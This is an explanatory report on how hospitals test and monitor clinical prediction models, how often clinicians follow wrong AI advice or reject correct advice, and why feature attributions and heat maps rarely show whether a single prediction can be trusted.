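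There is no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues in *Nature Health*, which found that the trials' methods and measures varied widely. Some researchers used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital that hears a model has "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask how many patients had the outcome, what the researchers measured and what result would have counted as a failure.

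Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads Project CANAIRI, which is developing guidance for them. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues also argue for local evaluation. London's earlier argument about black-box models depends on evidence of reliability, which a local test would supply.

### Launching on one or two wards

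A silent trial doesn't show how staff will respond to a model's output, and it can miss the effect of alert settings. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute a patient's alerts to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting with the second Epic sepsis model, its AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced the alerts that mattered. A hospital can run the same simulation on its silent-trial data before anyone relies on the alerts.

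In a limited launch, staff on one or two wards see the output while someone follows up every alert. The hospital needs a log of the alerts, what staff did about each one, how soon patients received treatment, and which cases the model missed. Analysts can assemble the log, but a clinician should lead the launch and have the authority to switch the model off. The hospital then compares the results with those from the same wards during the silent trial and, if possible, with those from similar wards that don't use the model. Without that second comparison, the hospital might credit the model for an improvement that came from extra staff.

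*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development. In one, Thomas and colleagues introduced software in stages, and consultants read cases a second time to look for any the software had missed. The second reading takes consultants' time, but it catches cases that following up alerts alone would not.

A hospital should stop a limited launch if alerts delay the care of other patients, if staff can't answer them all, or if staff start taking the lack of an alert as proof that a patient is well. The last problem is easy to overlook because the alert log doesn't record it.

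### Monitoring for dataset shift

A model that passes all these checks can still get worse if the patients change, the hospital records data differently, or a new treatment alters how the data relate to the outcome. These changes are called dataset shift. El Arab and colleagues cite work that linked harmful shifts to the COVID-19 pandemic and to changes in laboratory tests, patients' ages, and where patients were admitted from.

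In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems after launch in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before discrimination changed noticeably, so a hospital that watches only the AUROC could miss the start of a decline. Worse performance was more strongly associated with changes in when and whether data arrived than with changes in the patients. The study has a single author and does not identify the systems, so its results may not apply elsewhere.

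Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble. Staff can track these, and the number of alerts per 100 patients, without waiting for outcomes. If alerts fall from 18 to 6 per 100 patients in a week and the patients seem no different, someone should check the data feed. Comparing expected and observed events takes longer. A hospital that expects 100 events a month can do it monthly, but one that expects ten will need about ten months to collect as many.

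Kelly notes that many of these measures have no accepted limits, so each hospital has to set its own. If performance moves too far from its level at launch, he proposes recalibrating or retraining the model, investigating the cause, excluding a group of patients from its stated use, or suspending it. A hospital should investigate before it retrains, because the figures can worsen when the model is working as intended.

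### When treatment changes the measured accuracy

Imagine that a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. During a silent trial, the records show 30 cases, so the positive predictive value is 30%. After launch, staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of the 30 cases. The records now show only ten, and the measured positive predictive value falls to 10%. The alerts are as good as before, but successful treatment has made 20 correct ones look false. In 2019 Lenert and colleagues described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*

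Someone who saw only the counts could not tell whether early treatment had prevented cases or the model had begun to overstate risk. The Duke team warned of the danger that developers would then retrain the model on the new records. If they did, the model would stop flagging such patients, staff would stop treating them early, and the cases would return.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, they can cause that outcome. In 2025 van Amsterdam and colleagues examined this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Here is an invented example. Two groups of 100 patients have different tumours, and the model correctly predicts that fewer patients in group A will survive. Doctors treated everyone before the model was introduced, but afterwards they decide that treatment is futile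 in group A and stop offering it to those patients.

| | Everyone treated | Group A untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors in group B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUROC for predicting death | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Thirty more people die, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because the two groups' death rates now differ more. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved. Comparing expected with observed deaths would show a problem at first, because the model predicted 60 deaths in group A and 90 occurred. But if developers then recalibrated the model to the new death rate, its predictions would match the outcomes and the comparison would no longer show a problem.

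A silent trial would not have prevented this, because the model's predictions were accurate for patients who received treatment. The mistake was to treat a low chance of survival as evidence that treatment does not help. In this example, group A benefited greatly from treatment, but the model did not estimate that benefit.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep hiding the output for some patients. If a hospital randomly withheld one in ten sepsis alerts, and the model flagged 1,000 patients a year, about 100 would receive only the usual care. If 30 of them developed sepsis, the hospital would know that about 30% of its alerts were still correct. But if alerts prevent two-thirds of cases, as in the example above, about 20 of those 30 would have avoided sepsis had staff seen the alert. Withholding alerts would be hard to justify once the hospital had good evidence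 that they worked.

A randomised trial before full launch is easier to defend because nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. It also measures whether patients do better, which matters most. *AI as an intervention* points out that such trials are expensive and suggests making better use of existing data first. Analysts can use records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones. This costs less than a trial, but the estimate can be wrong if doctors chose treatments for reasons nobody recorded.

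El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues that found the same distortion in successfully deployed models. Kim and colleagues also showed that monitoring designed to account for this distortion could avoid harmful retraining. For this monitoring, a hospital has to record which patients staff treated because of an alert, but busy staff may not record their reasons reliably.

A hospital can also choose an outcome that treatment is less likely to change. For example, a physician could examine each flagged patient immediately and record whether infection is already likely. This takes time, and a physician who has seen the alert may be more inclined to agree with it. Treatment barely affects checks for missing or late data, but these checks don't measure whether the predictions are right.

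### Which hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. In the survey, these hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. For all or most of their models, 71% of them had checked accuracy, 57% had checked for bias, and 58% had evaluated or monitored the models after launch.

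These figures are an improvement on 2023, when federal data show that 44% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias and 63% had checked accuracy. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports on Nong and colleagues' earlier analysis of the 2023 survey and gives 44% as the share of hospitals that evaluated their models in-house, but the federal data suggest that this figure refers to bias. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used some form of predictive AI, but did not report how many checked it.

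The differences between hospitals in 2024 were large:

| Hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

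The true figures may be lower. Hospitals assessed themselves, with the survey usually answered by whoever knew most about their computer systems, and only about half of those invited replied. The survey didn't set a minimum standard, so a hospital could count a quick look at 50 records as an evaluation. 15% of the hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias.

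In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, jointly issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They ask hospitals to set up oversight of their AI tools, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after launch, and report safety events confidentially. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI already had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it.

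Some hospitals have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. Critical access hospitals, for example, have about 25 beds or fewer. If one admits 600 patients a year and 5% develop sepsis, it will see 30 cases a year, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 14 percentage points either way. Pooling results with similar hospitals that use the same model would give a better estimate of how well the model works in general. But pooled results could hide a broken laboratory feed at one hospital, so even the smallest hospital has to check its own data.

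## How often clinicians follow wrong predictions, and how this is measured

Even a model that has done well on a hospital's own patients will be wrong about some of them, and the clinician who reads the output may be the last person who could notice. To measure how often clinicians notice, researchers deliberately show them wrong predictions and record their decisions. The results vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

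### Why the clinician's first answer matters

The simplest measure is the share of wrong predictions that clinicians end up agreeing with. This measure counts both clinicians whom the model misled and clinicians who would have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two groups by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice.

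Suppose a clinician makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients in this way, and changes her mind only when the model disagrees with her:

| Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Patients | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All patients | | 100 | 79 |

Without the model, the clinician would have been right about 70 patients. With it, she corrected 15 of her errors and made six new ones, so she was right about 79. She would have been right about 80 if she had always followed the model, and right about 90 if she had known exactly when to follow it.

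The model was wrong about 20 patients, and the clinician's final answer agreed with it for 16 of them. A study that recorded only final answers would report that she followed 80% of the wrong predictions, although the model changed her answer for only six patients.

Schemmer and colleagues use two figures instead:

Share of errors repaired = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

Share of correct judgements kept = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

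The first measure counts only patients for whom the clinician was wrong and the model was right, and it falls when she under-relies on the model. The second counts only patients for whom she was right and the model was wrong, and it falls when she over-relies. Both leave out patients on whom she and the model agreed at first, since nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on. The two have to be read together, because a clinician who always followed the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored it would score the reverse.

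Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The 100 who saw predictions without explanations corrected 30% of their errors and kept 72% of their correct judgements. They mostly stuck to their first answers, which was understandable because the researchers had picked reviews that the model judged correctly only half the time.

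Other researchers use the same words differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, compares three schemes for labelling decisions. When a person is wrong at first and then switches to correct advice, the label is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Anyone who reads that clinicians "over-relied" on a model should therefore check what the researchers counted as over-reliance.

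### Following too often, or for the wrong patients

The two shares show what went wrong but not whether the clinician should follow the model less often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing the clinician with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

One definition of over-reliance starts with how often a person sides with the model when the two disagree. In the example, the clinician did so for 21 of 30 patients (70%). An ideal decision-maker would have done so only for the 20 patients about whom the model was right (67%). By this definition, the clinician over-relied on the model, but only by one patient.

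She nevertheless got 11 fewer patients right than the ideal. To explain the gap, Guo and colleagues ask how well someone could have done by following the model exactly as often as she did. That person would have followed it for all 20 patients about whom it was right and for one about whom it was wrong, and so would have been right about 89 patients:

Loss from following too often = 90 − 89 = 1 patient

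Loss from following for the wrong patients = 89 − 79 = 10 patients

Guo and colleagues call the second figure discrimination loss. It measures how poorly a person tells good advice from bad, and is unrelated to the model's AUROC. If the clinician had picked 21 of the 30 disagreements at random and followed the model in those, she would have been right about 77 patients on average. Using her own judgement about when to follow it, she was right about only two more. Telling her to be more sceptical would help little unless she also learned which predictions to doubt.

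Clinicians can reach the ideal of 90 only if something in the patient's data shows when the model is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all the model's errors were random, nobody could do better than by following it every time, and the realistic maximum would be 80. Researchers therefore have to estimate the maximum, which is difficult when every patient is different.

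Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. The participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' method can also give a missed case of sepsis more weight than an unnecessary blood test, whereas the two shares treat all errors alike.

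### Wrong advice about images

Most clinical experiments report simpler figures. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but the researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

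The physicians did much worse when the advice was inaccurate, regardless of where they believed it came from. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong and 28% got both right. Among the 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. These figures imply that the radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of such cases and the other physicians about 62%. Some of these errors would have happened without the advice, but the study can't show how many because it had no group without advice.

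Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both cases wrong "susceptible", which is a strong label to base on two cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, 25% would get both wrong by chance, which is close to the observed share. The experiment shows that inaccurate advice can mislead physicians in general, but it is weak evidence that some of them are especially susceptible to it.

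Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Sánchez (2026) appraises this experiment and eight other studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis.

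*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, recorded general practitioners' diagnoses of skin lesions before and after they saw invented AI output. Correct output raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 to 17 percentage points, and incorrect output lowered it by 24 points. The fall is measured from the doctors' own first answers, so their initial mistakes can't explain it. They also became slightly more confident after seeing the incorrect output.

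In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classified images with AI advice. They relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept their own judgements in both cases. This summary comes from *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), who had found something quite different among nurses.

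### Wrong advice about written cases

Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid survey panel. Each participant read 21 short invented cases, along with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each one, participants won or lost points and learned whether it was correct.

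Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 decisions that participants failed to make in time as rejections. Without those, the figures are 52% and 13%.

The participants made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted all the advice and 52% if they had rejected it all. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, even though they accepted half of the wrong advice. Since they gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, we can't tell from the study how many of them were misled by it.

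*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* dealt with this problem by hiding the AI's suggestions from some physicians. Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, about seven in ten of the matching errors in the first group would have happened without the AI.

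Training alone may not stop clinicians from following wrong predictions. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians who had been taught about AI were still misled by errors in a language model's advice, though they might have done even worse without the training.

Wrong recommendations can make clinicians' decisions worse even when correct ones barely improve them. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* measured how often clinicians choosing antidepressants for written cases made the same choice as experts. They did so 36% of the time without a recommendation and 30% with a wrong one. With a correct recommendation the figure was 38%, which was not a significant improvement. A model with this effect would need to be right far more often than wrong to avoid making decisions worse overall.

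### Correct advice that clinicians reject

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, although ignoring a correct warning can harm a patient just as badly. It is also harder to notice, because when a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert, the result looks like any other missed diagnosis unless someone checks the alert log.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians assessed images of the ear before and after seeing a model's diagnosis. They disagreed with the model at first in 499 of 1,300 assessments. What they did next mattered a great deal:

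| Response to the disagreement | Assessments | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's diagnosis | 395 | 379 | 16 |
| Rejected it | 104 | 33 | 71 |

The model may also have been wrong for some of the 71 wrong diagnoses that followed a rejection. Still, rejecting this model was usually a mistake. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing its output and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46, the model's output had matched the correct diagnosis, so it probably did not cause the change.

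Under-reliance may also explain why access to the language model GPT-4 barely helped physicians with difficult diagnoses in one trial. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may not have asked the questions that would have produced it. This is only one trial, and it used written cases. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so under-reliance would do more harm if physicians use newer models in the same way.

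When most of a model's advice is wrong, as with many sepsis alerts, a nurse can reasonably reject it after checking the patient.

### Physicians who could see what happened to their patients

Clinicians might learn to distrust a faulty model if they could see how patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive.

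The classification was worthless because the treatment worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the treatment, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the treatment's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

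| | Experiment 1: treatment works | Experiment 2: treatment is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Mean rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Mean rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

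In both experiments, the physicians gave the treatment more often to the patients the AI favoured and believed the treatment worked better for them. In the first experiment, this would have harmed the other group. An average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about seven of those 13 would have recovered if treated but not otherwise.

The labels also influenced the evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare recovery rates among only the patients she had treated, which were about 70% in both groups.

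Even that comparison was less decisive than Vinas and colleagues suggest. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points. A physician who started out believing the labels had seen little to force her to change her mind. The average rating for the "less sensitive" group was also almost exactly correct, and the error was rating the treatment too highly in the other group.

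The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the same share of patients recovered with or without treatment. The average physician left six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and most of them recovered anyway. That is too few patients to measure an effect precisely, but enough to make a true effect near 68 points very unlikely. The physicians seem to have given too much weight to the many patients who recovered after treatment and too little to those who recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality.

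Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI itself. After seeing outcomes that contradicted its classification, they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, somewhat above the neutral midpoint. Those who rated it more reliable did not treat patients differently from the rest.

Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and probably assumed that someone had already tested the AI. In practice, doctors would have a patient's history and their own knowledge of the disease, but they would rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, each immediately after the decision. If physicians can't detect a useless classification under those conditions, a hospital shouldn't count on them to detect one from everyday experience.

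### Why a trust questionnaire does not measure reliance

Ratings also failed to match behaviour in a study by Gaube and colleagues. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their diagnoses about as much as advice they thought came from a colleague.

Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7 after every case, before they learned whether the advice was correct. Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. These are averages, so they don't prove that individual nurses accepted advice they distrusted.

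Trust also changed over time, with no clear link to how often participants accepted wrong advice. Each participant saw one of two series of cases. In the first, average trust fell from 5.0 on the first case to 3.2 on the last, while in the second it did not decline steadily. Participants accepted 49% of wrong recommendations in the first series and 51% in the second.

Despite this, researchers usually measure trust in clinical AI by asking people about it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them through self-report. A hospital that surveys its staff this way may learn whether they like a model but not whether they catch its mistakes.

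### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians are usually better at resisting wrong advice. The clearest comparison comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without its help but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal with or without it.

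In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference among 21 clinicians who decided whether children's records suggested autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time. But only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so these percentages could easily change in a larger study.

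| Study | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 46% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Wrong in both cases with inaccurate advice | 42% | 28% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection* | Fall in scans called unremarkable after a false AI finding | 40 points | 0 points |
| Leroy and colleagues | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 0% | 67% |

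Gaube and colleagues compared radiologists with physicians in internal or emergency medicine, so the comparison reflects training in reading X-rays more than years of practice.

Experience can also make clinicians reject good advice. In the middle ear study, professors disagreed with the model less often than residents did, presumably because they made fewer mistakes. When they did disagree, they accepted the model's diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors were wrong in 15 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

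The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment had practised for 13 years on average, yet they behaved much like the members of the public whom the same researchers tested in 2025. This suggests that experience protects clinicians mainly by giving them knowledge they can use to check the advice. A radiologist who has seen thousands of brain scans can recognise a normal artery whatever the software has marked. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an invented disease, and few doctors have enough of it to check a risk score for an outcome they rarely see.

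That protection may weaken if clinicians come to depend on AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the doctors began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the decline.

### Error rates, difficulty and workload

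The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good model's would be. It was wrong in 25% of Gaube and colleagues' cases, 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' and 52% of Choudhury and colleagues'. Clinicians who expect a model to be right may check it less, so they could be more likely to miss a rare error. Some clinicians will learn to ignore a model that is often wrong.

The share of errors that clinicians follow is therefore a poor guide to total harm. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of patients and clinicians follow 80% of its errors. They will make 16 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. With a model that is wrong about 30% of patients, they will make 120, even if they follow only 40% of its errors.

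Accurate models also make this behaviour hard to measure. In 1,000 patients, the first model would make only 20 errors. If clinicians followed 16 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. This is one reason researchers plant extra errors, even though this makes experiments less realistic.

Clinicians may be worst at judging advice on difficult cases, when they most need it. Gaube and colleagues included two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Inaccurate advice had an especially large effect in these cases. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues also found that participants' trust in correct and wrong advice differed less for cases they considered difficult.

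How easily a clinician can check a prediction also depends on what the model predicts. A nurse who doubts an alert based on a high temperature can retake the temperature in a minute. A doctor who doubts a predicted risk of death within a year has no quick way to check it and has to rely on the model's record or on their own impression.

Heavy workloads give clinicians less time for such checks, and Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and large caseloads. The effect on reliance on AI is less clear. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants accepted almost the same share of wrong recommendations when they had 45 seconds per case as when they had no time limit. However, the timed and untimed cases were different, and a nurse answering a survey at home is under less pressure than one caring for several sick patients. On a busy ward, lack of time could lead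 staff to accept advice unchecked or to dismiss it.

### How far the experiments apply to practice

Experiments with written cases may exaggerate how often clinicians follow wrong predictions. Participants can't examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or wait an hour to see what happens, and no one will be hurt if they are wrong. Online experiments also leave out steps like those at Duke, where a nurse and a physician both consider a sepsis alert before anyone acts on it.

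These studies may also underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong predictions. People who know they are in a study of AI advice have a reason to look for mistakes, and they usually consider one case at a time without interruption. In some experiments, participants also learn the correct answer after each case, which clinicians seldom do.

A more realistic simulation suggests that the usual division into right and wrong decisions is too simple. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure in a physical simulation of intensive care. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial doses varied widely even though they had the same information, so there was often no single correct dose. Choudhury and colleagues also cite work in which intensive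 care clinicians accepted part of an AI's advice, rejected part of it, or put off the decision, responses that a study allowing only "accept" or "reject" would miss.

Trials in clinical practice can show whether a model helps overall, even if clinicians follow some of its errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and an earlier analysis found the same rate of false positives in both groups. The benefits evidently outweighed the harm from any cancers that radiologists missed by following the AI's errors. The trial was not designed to count these missed cancers, and its result applies to one system in one screening programme.

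Few studies provide this kind of evidence. Strong and colleagues found that researchers mostly measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes. Of the 140 studies, 121 reported a positive result, but what they measured ranged from diagnostic accuracy to whether users liked the software.

The experiments show convincingly that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate, since this happened in several specialties and with several kinds of model. Their percentages can't be applied to a particular ward, where the staff, the model and the time available for checking will all be different. A hospital could estimate its own figures by asking clinicians to record a judgement before they see the output. If the results resembled those for the clinician in the first example, the first judgement would be right and the prediction wrong for only ten in every 100 patients.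 Measuring how often clinicians keep their judgement in such cases, to within ten percentage points, would take about 920 patients in total.

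## Whether explanations and uncertainty displays help clinicians spot errors

To reject a model's errors but keep its correct predictions, a clinician needs some way to tell them apart. The patient's record sometimes provides one. Developers also try to help by displaying which data led to the output or an estimate of how reliable the output is for this patient. In experiments with clinicians, explanations have mostly helped less than hoped. Reliability estimates look more promising, but the best evidence for them comes from studies of people who aren't clinicians.

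### Dividing a risk among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. One common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The program starts with the model's average prediction, enters the patient's values one at a time and records how the prediction changes. In place of the values it has not yet entered, it uses values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

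Suppose a sepsis model uses only lactate and blood pressure, and a patient has a high lactate and a low blood pressure:

| Values revealed | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 20% |
| Blood pressure only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

If the program reveals lactate first, lactate adds 10 points and blood pressure adds another 20. In the opposite order, blood pressure adds 6 points and lactate adds 24. SHAP averages the two orders:

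Lactate = (10 + 24) ÷ 2 = 17 points

Blood pressure = (20 + 6) ÷ 2 = 13 points

The shares add up to the 30-point difference between the average risk and this patient's risk. With dozens of inputs, there are too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the shares. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the patient's data, fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

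These shares show a doctor which inputs raised this patient's score above the average. She can't conclude that lowering the lactate would lower the patient's risk, because the shares describe the model, not the disease. They also don't show that 40% is correct, since a model that doubled every patient's true risk would produce shares that looked just as sensible.

The shares also depend on choices the doctor can't see. If the program compares the patient with others in intensive care instead of the whole hospital, the average changes and so do the shares. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the method may split the credit between them, so both look unimportant.

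### Turning an image into a heat map

For an image, the simplest method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.7000. If brightening one pixel would raise the score to 0.7030 and brightening another would raise it to 0.7001, the first pixel gets 30 times the weight of the second. The program converts the weights to colours and lays them over the X-ray.

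Grad-CAM, which is common in medical studies, works on a coarse grid of features inside the network instead of on pixels. It weights each feature by its influence on the score, adds the features up and enlarges the result to fit the image. The grid may have only seven squares on each side, so one square can be larger than the abnormality a radiologist is looking for.

A heat map marks the regions of an image that affect the model's score most. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that it doesn't show what the model "focused" on within those regions. A red patch over the lower left lung could reflect an infection, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner.

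Some heat maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, and several methods still produced almost the same map. Grad-CAM passed this test, but a clinician could not tell from a single map whether the method behind it had passed.

### Why an explanation cannot vouch for one prediction

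Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods can't tell a clinician whether to believe a particular prediction. The brightest part of a heat map usually contains both relevant and irrelevant information. The clinician has to guess which information the model used, and will tend to assume it was whatever a doctor would look for. A map that highlights the right place can therefore reassure her even when the model has responded to something irrelevant.

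An explanation can also be wrong about the model, and clinicians rarely know how often that happens. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have hospitals validate models thoroughly, but they accept that developers can use explanations to look for faults in a model as a whole.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut to someone who didn't know what the shortcut was. They trained image networks, including some that read X-rays, to rely on a planted shortcut such as a text tag or a background blur. The explanation methods did poorly, especially with the blur, which affects the whole image and so has no location for a heat map to mark. Some methods also suggested a shortcut in networks that had not learned one.

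Despite these criticisms, examining how a model makes its predictions can help people find errors. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data shows that experts can recognise a dangerous pattern once they can read it, though they were reading the model itself and not an approximation of it. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find suspicious features in their COVID-19 models, but they also altered images to test whether those features mattered. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide for evaluating explanations, recommends comparing the most influential inputs across many correct and incorrect predictions, which can reveal a common cause of failure. But it warns that the same inputs may dominate both groups, in which case knowing them wouldn't help a clinician tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

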